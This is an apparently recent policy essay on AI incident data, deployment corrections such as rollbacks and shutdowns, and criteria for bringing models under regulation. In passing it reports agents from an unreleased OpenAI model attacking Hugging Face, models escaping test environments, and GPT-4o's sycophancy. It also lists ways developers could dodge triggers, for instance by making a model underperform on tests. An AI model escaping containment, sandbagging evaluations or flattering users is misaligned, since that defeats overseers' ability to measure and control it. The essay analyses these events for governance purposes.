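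These numbers were far too small to measure a trend, so the researchers used other data. They scaled up ChatGPT's user numbers to estimate how many Americans used any chatbot, and applied OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users have such conversations. They took the share of bad answers from OpenAI's tests on difficult conversations. That share was about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

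| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million | Tripled |
| Conversations with a bad answer | 2.4 million | 4 million | Up by about 70% |
| Share with a bad answer | 60% | 33% | Down by a little under half |

The researchers classified the trend as mitigating. When they allowed for uncertainty in each estimate, their model gave that category a weight of about 59%, against 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

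This conclusion depends almost entirely on OpenAI's figures and very little on the incident records. The researchers applied the same 0.15% to two whole years, so their exposure trend reflects only the growth in users and would miss any change in the share who confide in chatbots. OpenAI chose hard test conversations, so the estimate of 4 million bad answers is probably too high. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots improved as ChatGPT did, although OpenAI's share of users fell from around 80% to 60% over the period. It is still plausible that chatbots got better at these conversations.

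The researchers could not classify some harms, including AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies, wrongful arrests after facial-recognition errors, and investment scams that used deepfakes. Attackers don't publish how many people they target, and their failed attempts mostly go unreported.

### Testing three sets of rules against 480 incidents

Incident records might also show whether oversight works when a system fails. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) narrowed 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database to 480 that dated from 2020 to 2026 and were relevant to oversight after release. They excluded cases of deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, impersonation and copyright disputes.

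They compared these incidents with the EU AI Act, NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Software searched the news reports and the database's own fields for signs of compliance with each provision. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown" counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system. For the duty to report serious incidents, the software looked for both a marker of severity and evidence of a report. It then labelled each case compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking enough evidence.

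| Rules | What the study looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitoring after release | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Report of a serious incident | No evidence in 82.9% of applicable incidents |
| NIST framework | Continuous monitoring | Evidence in 9.4% |
| NIST framework | Recall, suspension or removal | Evidence in 57.5% |
| NIST framework | Overall alignment | High in 48.8% |
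| GDPR | Overall compliance, in 219 applicable incidents | 3.7% compliant, 4.1% non-compliant, 92.2% unclear |
| GDPR, Article 35 | Assessment of privacy risks | Evidence in 0.4% |

By this measure, 47 incidents (9.8%) were non-compliant under at least two sets of rules. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, and outsiders such as journalists, users and regulators found the rest. The study rates 87.5% of those 24 as at least partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of the others. Under the NIST framework, 95.8% of the 24 showed high or moderate alignment, compared with 58.1% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues conclude that companies should improve their internal monitoring first.

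The Article 72 comparison is partly circular. The software used how an incident was discovered as evidence of monitoring, so an incident that the company itself discovered was likely to count as compliant. The 24 cases are also unusual, as Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, because the database probably misses problems that companies find and fix quietly.

News stories are also a poor place to look for proof of compliance. A reporter covering a wrongful arrest has little reason to mention whether the police assessed the privacy risks beforehand, so the absence of such assessments from 99.6% of the records is weak evidence that nobody made them. Article 72, which does not apply yet, covers only high-risk systems, but the 77.1% is a share of all 480 incidents. Mumtaz and colleagues accept that missing evidence is not a legal finding, but they still label many of these cases non-compliant. No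 legal experts checked the software's labels, and the study's list of criteria omits the privacy assessment. The study's most reliable finding is that public records seldom contain what a regulator would need to judge a company's monitoring.

### Mismatched definitions and a common template

Incident collections and laws also define incidents differently, as Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) show in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. For example, in November 2026 the OECD listed as an incident Claude's deletion of a law professor's lecture notes, which the professor later recovered. The deletion would hardly count as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, or as a critical safety incident in California. If Claude had only come close to deleting the notes, the AI Incident Database could have counted it as a near miss, while the OECD would have had to classify it as a hazard.

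There is no agreed way to count repeated or widespread harm either. The AI Incident Database lists a romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people as one incident, the same as a self-driving bus that hit a stone wall in Japan without injuring anyone. Sidhu and colleagues leave open whether a recurring failure should count as one incident or many.

They do propose a common reporting template. The reporter files an initial report, then follow-up and final reports under the same number as more facts emerge. The form asks for:

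- when the incident began, when someone detected it and when the system returned to normal
- the model's name and version, its intended and actual use, its autonomy and its connections to other tools
- who suffered harm, what kind of harm it was, how many users and non-users it affected, and the economic damage
- suspected causes, such as the data, the model, the user's behaviour or the company's organisation

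Reporters can mark dates and quantities as known, estimated or unknown, so they don't have to wait for certainty or invent a precise figure. This would make individual reports much easier to compare. But the form has no field for the system's total usage, so analysts can't tell from a report whether fifty affected users are 5% of a small product's customers or a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's. It also has no field for how someone discovered the incident. Such a field would help analysts notice when reporting habits change.

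### The missing exposure figures

With better data, researchers can estimate how often incidents occur relative to use, as they have for self-driving cars. US law requires companies to report certain crashes, and the federal regulator recorded 537 in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per million miles fell by about 42%, from 9.4 to under 5.5. They still had to estimate the 2025 mileage from milestones Waymo posted online and estimates of its share of the industry, which ranged from 49% to 68%. Using either extreme instead of the average would put the 2025 rate between about 4.4 and 7.5, still below the 2024 rate.

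For chatbots and agents, the most useful figures would be the number of conversations or tasks each month, broken down by country, age group and kind of use. Developers would also need to publish how many failures they found and how hard they looked, using the same methods each time. Otherwise a company that searches its logs more thoroughly will appear to have a more dangerous model.

Developers have several likely reasons to resist publishing detailed usage figures. The figures would help competitors and can bring bad publicity. Journalists soon turned OpenAI's percentages for distressed users into headlines about a million people, but they could not do the same for Gemini because Google had not released a comparable figure by May 2026. Families are already suing chatbot companies over suicides, and a published count of dangerous conversations could help them argue that a company knew about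 the risk.

Privacy is a weaker reason not to publish data. It justifies withholding conversation logs and figures for very small groups, but a monthly total for a whole country reveals almost nothing about any individual.

A company could protect its commercial secrets by publishing its usage as an index, with the first year set at 100. An analyst comparing two years needs only the ratio of usage between them. In the earlier example, usage rose from 100 to 300 while reports doubled, so reports per conversation fell by a third.

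## Whether a failure can be stopped once it is found

On Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI realised that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic. It rewrote the model's standing instructions that night, which reduced the flattery without retraining. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI could do both because every copy of the model ran on servers it controlled.

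### From a filter to a shutdown

A year and a half earlier, in *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) had urged developers to prepare a range of such responses. They took the idea from cybersecurity, where companies plan for break-ins that their defences fail to prevent. They group the responses into five types: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, restricting its abilities, restricting its uses, and shutting it down. The table rearranges these from mild to severe and adds returning to an earlier version, which O'Brien and colleagues treat mainly as a fallback for customers.

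| Response | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Changed instructions or filters | Rewrites the standing instructions, or blocks outputs that look like malware or a virus's genome | GPT-4o, 27 April 2025 |
| Limits on users | Bans accounts, caps requests per hour, or admits only an approved list | Claude Mythos 5.1, open only to vetted users |
| Limits on functions | Removes web browsing, fine-tuning or another feature | Grok's image editing, January 2026 |
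| Return to an earlier version | Replaces the model with its predecessor | GPT-4o, from 28 April 2025 |
| Withdrawal | Takes the model off the market | Microsoft's Tay after 16 hours, Meta's Galactica after three days |
| Halting all copies | Stops every running copy, including internal ones, and may delete the parameters | OpenAI's halt system of November 2026 can stop individual jobs |

A developer can use mild responses on weak evidence because they cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend requiring little evidence for filtering outputs and much more for shutdown. Heim and Koessler use the same reasoning when they argue that a measure as crude as training compute should trigger only light requirements.

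Most of these responses contain a failure without fixing it. If someone uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen, the developer can disable that person's account within minutes, but changing the model so that it refuses the next person may take weeks of training and testing. Disabling the account also does very little if that person has already shared the design.

The scheme also depends on deciding beforehand who may act. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a model starts, between one and two in the morning, to give answers unrelated to users' questions. An automatic rule cuts off most customers once users have marked more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory. By five, the night team has worked out that someone or something is hacking the service, and its leader shuts the model down without waking the chief executive.

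Companies have adopted parts of this. They ban accounts, filter outputs and restrict their riskiest models to approved users. In its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI also promises to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a "Critical" level of risk until the company has specified adequate safeguards. One sign of that level is that a model, given only a general goal, can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target. Fortune (2026) reported in July that, after the Hugging Face break-in, safety experts suggested OpenAI's models might already have reached the Critical level.

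OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Fortune (2026). But the promise to halt is voluntary, and OpenAI decides whether a model has reached the critical level. The Preparedness Framework applies regardless of training compute, while OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, relies on compute thresholds.

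### How long responses have taken

| Case | Warning | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Faulty update released, 24–25 April 2025 | New instructions on 27 April, rollback from 28 April | About 3 to 4 days |
| Grok | First notice from Malaysia's regulator, 3 January 2026 | Paying users only from 9 January, limits on editing announced 14 January | 6 and 11 days |
| Waymo | Cars enter closed freeway lanes, 9 November 2026 | California's freeway ban, 11 November | 2 days |
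| OpenAI's halt system | An order to halt | The job's output stops | Up to 35 seconds |

The delays are measured from different starting points, so they can't be used to rank the responses. Responding to a failure involves noticing it, deciding what to do and doing it, and each step takes time. For GPT-4o, noticing the failure took up most of the delay.

By late December 2025, people on the social network X were routinely asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photos of women to show them in bikinis or transparent clothing. Grok posted the results publicly, so anyone could see the failure. By one count, users made about 6,700 sexualised images an hour on 5 and 6 January. If that rate had held for the 11 days between Malaysia's first notice and xAI's announcement of new limits, they would have made nearly 1.8 million.

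Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did so a day later. Fortune (2026) reported that Malaysia's regulator had judged the replies from X and xAI "insufficient to prevent harm or ensure legal compliance". Both countries have strict laws against online pornography, so they had grounds to act without a compute threshold or an AI law.

On 14 January xAI said it had stopped the Grok account on X from editing images to put real people in revealing clothing. The next morning the Associated Press found that free users could still edit images through a button on X and on Grok's own website and app (*Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, Kurtenbach, 2026). A free account in California could still produce pictures of people in bikinis.

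Malaysia restored access after 12 days, once X had announced more safeguards, and Indonesia after 22. The blocks probably put pressure on xAI, but they also cut off every harmless use of Grok in those countries and left the model running everywhere else. People were still making sexual deepfakes with it in June. xAI had the same technical control over its model as OpenAI had over GPT-4o, so its response seems to have been slow and partial mostly because the company was unwilling to act faster or do more.

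OpenAI's newest tool shortens only the last step, carrying out a halt order. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which the company published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop the model output of a job (a computing task, such as a training run) within 35 seconds of the order. That speed matters when a failure does damage quickly. O'Brien and colleagues cite Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012. Spread evenly over an hour, that is about $4.3 million every 35 seconds.

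But someone has to notice the failure before ordering a halt. If that takes three days, as it did for OpenAI with GPT-4o, a 35-second halt adds only about a hundredth of one percent to the delay. In July, Hugging Face itself noticed and stopped the attack on its systems, so a faster halt at OpenAI would have helped only if OpenAI had known what its agents were doing. Stopping a model's output also doesn't recall an email it has sent or end a program it has started on someone else's computer.

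### California's freeway ban on Waymo

Regulators can act on evidence from use, as they have with driverless cars. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs robotaxis in several American cities. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) added a ban on freeway driving to the company's permit, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. The DMV called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Another car had tried to get past police who were holding back traffic.

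*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On those dates, the California DMV acted within two days of the last incident. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) dates the entry of three cars into a closure on Route 101 to 5 November, which would mean the DMV acted within six days. By Waymo's account, nobody had been hurt in the closed-lane incidents on which the DMV acted.

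The order covered only California, but by 17 November Waymo had stopped freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Its cars kept running on city streets. Two days later it filed two recalls with the federal road safety regulator, covering 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet.

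Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes two recalls, neither of which requires anyone to return a car. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had no fix for that yet, so for now the remedy is to keep the cars off freeways.

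The DMV could act this quickly because Waymo needs its permission to operate. When it issued Waymo's deployment permit, the California DMV (2021) explained that a company needs one to offer a driverless service commercially, and a second authorisation from another state agency to carry passengers. Under rules from 2026, emergency officials can also electronically order a company to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Sierra Daily News reports that the same rules require more data from companies and that the DMV may restrict or suspend a company's permit if its cars do not follow such an order.

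| What the regulator relies on | Waymo | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | A state permit that the DMV can restrict | No permit needed before release in the EU or the United States |
| Reports from use | Companies must report certain crashes | Companies must report some incidents, under narrow definitions |
| A known operator | Waymo runs and updates every car | The developer runs hosted models, but many other companies build on them; anyone can run an open-weight model |
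| A function that can be switched off separately | Freeways, while city streets stay open | Hard to separate: finding a software flaw helps both attackers and defenders |
| Failures that outsiders can see | Police and road workers see a car in a closed lane | Many failures happen in private conversations |

The EU comes closest to similar powers over AI models. Article 93 of its AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. But the Commission has no steady supply of reports, comparable to crash reports, to help it decide when to use that power.

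Even with these advantages, regulators have not made every fix work. In June, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). The DMV had also imposed restrictions after similar incidents on 18 May. By October the cars were entering closed lanes again. The federal regulator is separately investigating whether a software update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing stopped school buses, since most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

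The regulators could tell that the earlier fixes might have failed because evidence kept coming in. The freeway ban will stay until Waymo shows the DMV that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. With Grok, journalists discovered the next morning that the new limits had gaps.

### Models that anyone can download

None of this works for open-weight models, which O'Brien and colleagues exclude from their scheme because a developer can't enforce restrictions on a model once other people have its parameters. The developer can remove the files from its website, publish a corrected version and warn users. But existing copies will keep working, and someone who wants the dangerous behaviour has good reason to keep the old version.

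Authorities can still act through the computers that run the model. Most large-scale use of AI happens in cloud companies' data centres. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power, give the police a direct line for reporting misuse, help trace harmful activity to a customer, and shut down the model responsible.

How much this achieves depends on the size of the model. At two bytes per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so one copy needs at least 11 A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few people own that many. But the paper's example of a customer worth checking is a new one who rents more than 1,000 chips for three months, enough to run about 90 copies. Someone who rents 11 chips to attack a single target would not stand out. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to half a byte each,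 takes up about 4 gigabytes and can run on a laptop, so no cloud company can stop it there.

Other people can also make the model less dangerous without changing it. Software companies can repair the flaws it is good at exploiting, and firms that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences. These defences take time to put in place, so a developer can offer the model on its own servers for some months before publishing the parameters. If monitoring finds a serious problem in that period, the developer can still withdraw the model. Monitoring may miss problems that appear only after someone removes the safeguards, so the developer would have to test for those separately.

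Someone can also steal a closed model's parameters. The developer can then switch off its own copies but not the stolen ones, so all its other responses to a failure depend on keeping the parameters secure.

### Who bears the cost and who decides

Microsoft withdrew Tay and Meta withdrew Galactica before many people relied on them. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, and other companies have built products on the models behind it. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could break those products, and in some industries could cause deaths or serious economic harm.

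They recommend that developers and their most critical customers agree on fallbacks beforehand, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff. A developer could also keep serving an approved list of customers, such as emergency services, while cutting off everyone else, though an attacker might break into an approved account. A contract that promises to keep a service running 99.9% of the time could push a company to restore a model before it is safe.

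Returning to an earlier version of a model can bring back failures that an update fixed. One GPT-5 update reduced the share of bad answers in OpenAI's difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide from 23% to 9%. If OpenAI had reversed that update because of an unrelated fault, the share would have risen back to 23%.

A company that withdraws a model also loses customers to competitors that keep theirs running, which gives it a reason to wait. To reduce hesitation, O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic triggers for failures that are too fast for people to handle. They also describe Toyota's production lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line.

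In another of the paper's examples, the decision to stop is separate from the decision to restart. During the COVID-19 pandemic, drug companies paused several trials after a participant fell ill. An independent board then investigated and made a recommendation, which regulators could accept or question. An AI company could likewise let a shift leader stop a model but require an outside review before anyone restarts it. The disadvantage is that restarting after a false alarm takes more work. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one of its trials.

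### California's proposed emergency shutdown power

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Governor Newsom revived the idea of a "kill switch" from the AI safety bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The review he ordered came out on 18 November. Its recommendations include requiring companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and allowing the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Officials do not yet have that power.

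The Governor of California justifies the authority to act by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. The state argues that without this authority, such incidents could become more frequent and people could lose control of the technology.

There is also an economic argument for letting the state order a shutdown, because a company does not bear the whole cost of an accident. Suppose a day's shutdown would cost a developer $100 million and its users another $100 million, while an accident would do $10 billion of damage, of which the developer would have to pay $1 billion. The shutdown is worth it for society as a whole if the chance of an accident that day is above 2%, but for the developer only if the chance is above 10%. Between those figures, the state would have reason to order a shutdown that the company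 would rather avoid. If several companies' models shared the same flaw, an order to all of them would also remove each company's fear of losing customers to a rival.

The main argument against the power is that officials would have to estimate that chance in a hurry, knowing less than the company does. A mistaken order would also cut off people far outside California, including hospitals and emergency services that officials had not considered. A governor could threaten a shutdown to pressure a company for political reasons. An order to the developer also cannot stop a stolen or downloaded copy, which may pose the greatest danger.

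Lawmakers could reduce most of these risks by following the example of the freeway ban. The DMV restricted one part of Waymo's service, gave its reasons and set a condition for lifting the restriction. An order to an AI company could similarly require it to switch off a single function first. The order could also expire after a few days unless a court extended it, and exempt critical customers listed in advance. The duty to prepare and test shutdown procedures is easier to defend than the power to issue such orders, because the duty would be useful even if the state never issued one.

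Any such law would also have to cover models that a company uses only internally. An unreleased OpenAI model was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so an order in July 2026 that covered only released models would have left that model running.

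## What should bring a model or a company under oversight

The power to restrict or shut down a model is useful only if the law covers that model. In laws on powerful models, legislators have so far based coverage mainly on training compute. They could change the compute threshold or use another criterion, such as the company's size, the model's measured ability or how people use it.

| Trigger | Would catch | Would miss | When it is known | How to check it | How to avoid it |
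|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed compute threshold | Large training runs | Efficient and distilled models | Before training | Company and cloud records | Distil a larger model |
| Compute relative to the largest run | The dozen or so largest new models each year | The same models, and older ones that others overtake | Once rivals' figures are known | The same records, for every developer | Stay just below the line |
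| Company revenue or research spending | All of a large developer's models, released or not | Small firms with dangerous models | Before any particular model exists | Audited accounts | Move work to a partner |
| Pretraining loss | Strong base models | Gains from reinforcement learning | During pre-training | Tests on text that an auditor holds | Train in a way that worsens the score but not the model |
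| Capability index | Able models, however trained | Specialised tools | After training | Repeat the tests | Make the model underperform |
| Number of users | Mass-market products | Internal, stolen and little-used models | After release | Usage records | Split a service into several |
| Sector or autonomy | Hiring tools; agents that can spend money | Uses that nobody declares | When someone sets up the product | Product documents and logs | Relabel the product |
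| Inference compute | Long agent runs; heavy use | Quick misuse; models on private machines | During use | Developer and cloud logs | Spread a task over many accounts |
| None: duties for all | Every developer the regulator knows of | Developers it has never heard of | Always | Registration | Don't register |

### Moving the compute threshold

Since June 2026, Anthropic has been proposing a federal law for large developers that would use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In October the company confirmed that it had given members of Congress a draft bill based on its proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

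David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, replied that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies", but that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his post. On 30 November he added that the threshold was about a hundredth of the compute used for leading models, and that rich laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

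The hundredfold gap is about right for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but not for most of Anthropic's 2026 models, which were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Sacks's argument about cost is stronger. A start-up can already raise the $7 million or so that a 10^25 FLOP training run costs at Heim and Koessler's prices, and the price keeps falling. But if the law also set a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, as the state laws do for their heavier duties, a start-up with $20 million in sales would be exempt, and so would its model, however capable it was. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to define a large developer.

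Deciding who must be evaluated is also separate from deciding what the government may do afterwards. A lower threshold for evaluation would cover more models without giving officials more power over them. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that this restriction could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is today.

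It would also bring in more models every year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the numbers in three steps:

1. They projected the growth of all AI computing. Past data suggested 6.3-fold a year and another forecast suggested 3.4-fold. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, which comes to about 4.1-fold.
2. They assumed that 40% of this compute would go into training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest would go to running models, experiments and other uses.
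3. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of it went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. They then drew models at random from each size range until the models had used up its share.

| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
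| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far, new models each year | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The last row stays almost flat because the distribution of model sizes relative to the largest training run changes little from year to year. As total compute grows, the whole distribution moves up past any fixed threshold.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) bases its forecast instead on investment in the largest training run, the price of chips and the length of the run. Its median forecast is about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with 10 in a cautious scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. For 2030, the median is 235, with 61 in the cautious scenario and 528 in the aggressive one. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model built on it as one model, so a law that counted each version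 separately would cover more.

The law firm Crowell & Moring reported only a handful of models above 10^26 in 2026, which suggests that the cautious scenario is more accurate so far. Both forecasts extrapolate from past training runs, so they could be too high if developers can stay at the frontier without larger runs. They also undercount small models, because they cover only models notable enough to enter Epoch AI's database.

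A relative threshold would keep the regulator's workload steady, and it would cover about 15 models a year, within the 10 to 20 that Erben and colleagues want to cover. But it would miss efficient models. If GPT-6 Astra's 9.4 × 10^26 operations are the largest run, the threshold today would be 9.4 × 10^25, almost the same as the American one, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models would probably still be below it. If a rival then trained a model with 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would rise to 3 × 10^26, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer be covered, even though it hadn't changed. Developers would also lose the certainty that makes compute thresholds attractive, since they can't know the size of a competitor's next run.

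### The company as the unit

A law can instead attach duties to a company. The state laws do this in part through their revenue test, but only for developers that have already crossed the compute threshold.

A revenue threshold would be easy to verify because accountants already audit revenue. However, it would miss a laboratory with $2 billion from investors and no product, which could still train a frontier model. It could also cover a supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales that might use AI only to predict demand for milk. A threshold based on AI research spending would include the laboratory and leave out the supermarket. Such spending is harder to define, because the law would have to put a yearly figure on chips that one company buys and uses for years, another rents by the hour and a third receives from an investor in exchange for shares.

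Legislators could avoid some of that accounting by setting a threshold for a company's yearly research compute. Suppose a developer uses 10^27 operations in a year on experiments, generating artificial data, and training runs, none larger than 5 × 10^25. None of its models crosses the American threshold, but the company would be at ten times a company-wide threshold of 10^26 a year. It would stay covered even if it distilled a large model into a small one or never released its best model. In the Hugging Face case, officials would not have needed to know how many operations went into the internal model.

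A company could try to avoid oversight by moving its research to a partner, so the law would have to add up the spending of companies that work together. A trigger based on the company also doesn't settle which of a large developer's models need testing. Fully evaluating every small model that Google trains would be excessive, so the regulator still needs some measure of the models themselves. A trigger based on company size would also miss a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model for hacking, or a tool like MegaSyn, a drug-design program that its users adapted to find poisons.

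### Pretraining loss

OpenAI and Anthropic have both considered limits based on what training achieves instead of how much computation it takes. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. The model reads text it has not seen before and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is then:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that actually came next)

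A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 25% would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is the same measurement expressed as e^loss, and lower is better for both. The first model's perplexity would be 2 and the second's would be 4, as if they were guessing between two and four equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models' perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. He proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would not cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes him as expecting further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity (the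 same as loss) of about 0.68 to 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, a model at that level gives the right token a typical probability of about 50%.

Loss has an advantage over compute as a measure because it falls when methods improve, even if the number of operations stays the same. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, so a year's improvement at the old rate now takes about seven weeks. However, the test set is small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

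Anthropic's Kaplan replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit, the first being that it leaves out reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures come from *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
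|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concludes that loss sets a lower bound but no upper bound on what a model can do. A regulator would therefore have good reason to test a model with a low loss, but poor reason to exclude one because its loss is high.

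Kaplan's second drawback is that a developer could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss gets worse but the model stays as strong. The third is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). These two objections are stronger against a ban on crossing the line than against a duty to be tested, because a developer has much less reason to redesign its training to avoid an evaluation than to avoid a halt.

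Companies' losses are hard to compare even if nobody cheats. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total negative log probability of 1,800. A model that splits the passage into 1,500 tokens has a loss of 1.2 per token, while one that splits it into 2,000 has a loss of 0.9. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the models would also have to be tested on the same text. At present each company tests on its own data, so only the shapes of their loss curves are comparable. An outside auditor could test every base model on a common text that it keeps secret.

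### Capability indices

Along with loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also proposes placing outside auditors inside the laboratories to check the numbers for models that only the laboratories can use.

For overall capability, Kaplan suggests an index such as Epoch AI's, which relies on a method from exam marking called item response theory. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that the method puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that analysts can score a model that has taken only some of the tests. In a common version of the method:

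expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. Suppose D is 127 and a is 0.1. GPT-4o, with a capability of 127, has an expected score of 50%, compared with about 82% for o1 and 90% for o3. The analyst works backwards from many such scores to find the best-fitting values of C and D.

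An index of this kind reflects improvements from data, algorithms and reinforcement learning, which a count of operations cannot do. But it can be calculated only once the model exists, and a company can lower the score by training the model to fail or giving it too few tokens during testing. Because the index averages over subjects, a tool that could only design toxins would also get a very low score. A regulator would therefore need separate tests for the most dangerous abilities.

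### Reach and use

The number of users is a natural trigger for oversight of harms that grow with the size of the audience. A user threshold like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act would cover ChatGPT but not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which had no users. It could also prioritize Claude Fable 5.1 over the more dangerous Mythos 5.1, which has far fewer users because Anthropic vets them.

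For harms such as unfair hiring, the sector in which a model is used matters more than the model's size. The EU's rules for high-risk systems, once they apply, will cover a recruitment tool whether the model inside it is large or small. Such rules fit general-purpose models badly, because one customer can use a model to screen job applicants while another uses it to write recipes, and the developer may not know how each customer is using it.

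A law could also apply when a model acts without a person approving each step, for example by running programs or sending payments. That would have covered the July agents. But a model's autonomy depends on its setup, which a user can change in minutes by connecting new tools. A company could also avoid the rule by having an employee approve every step without reading it.

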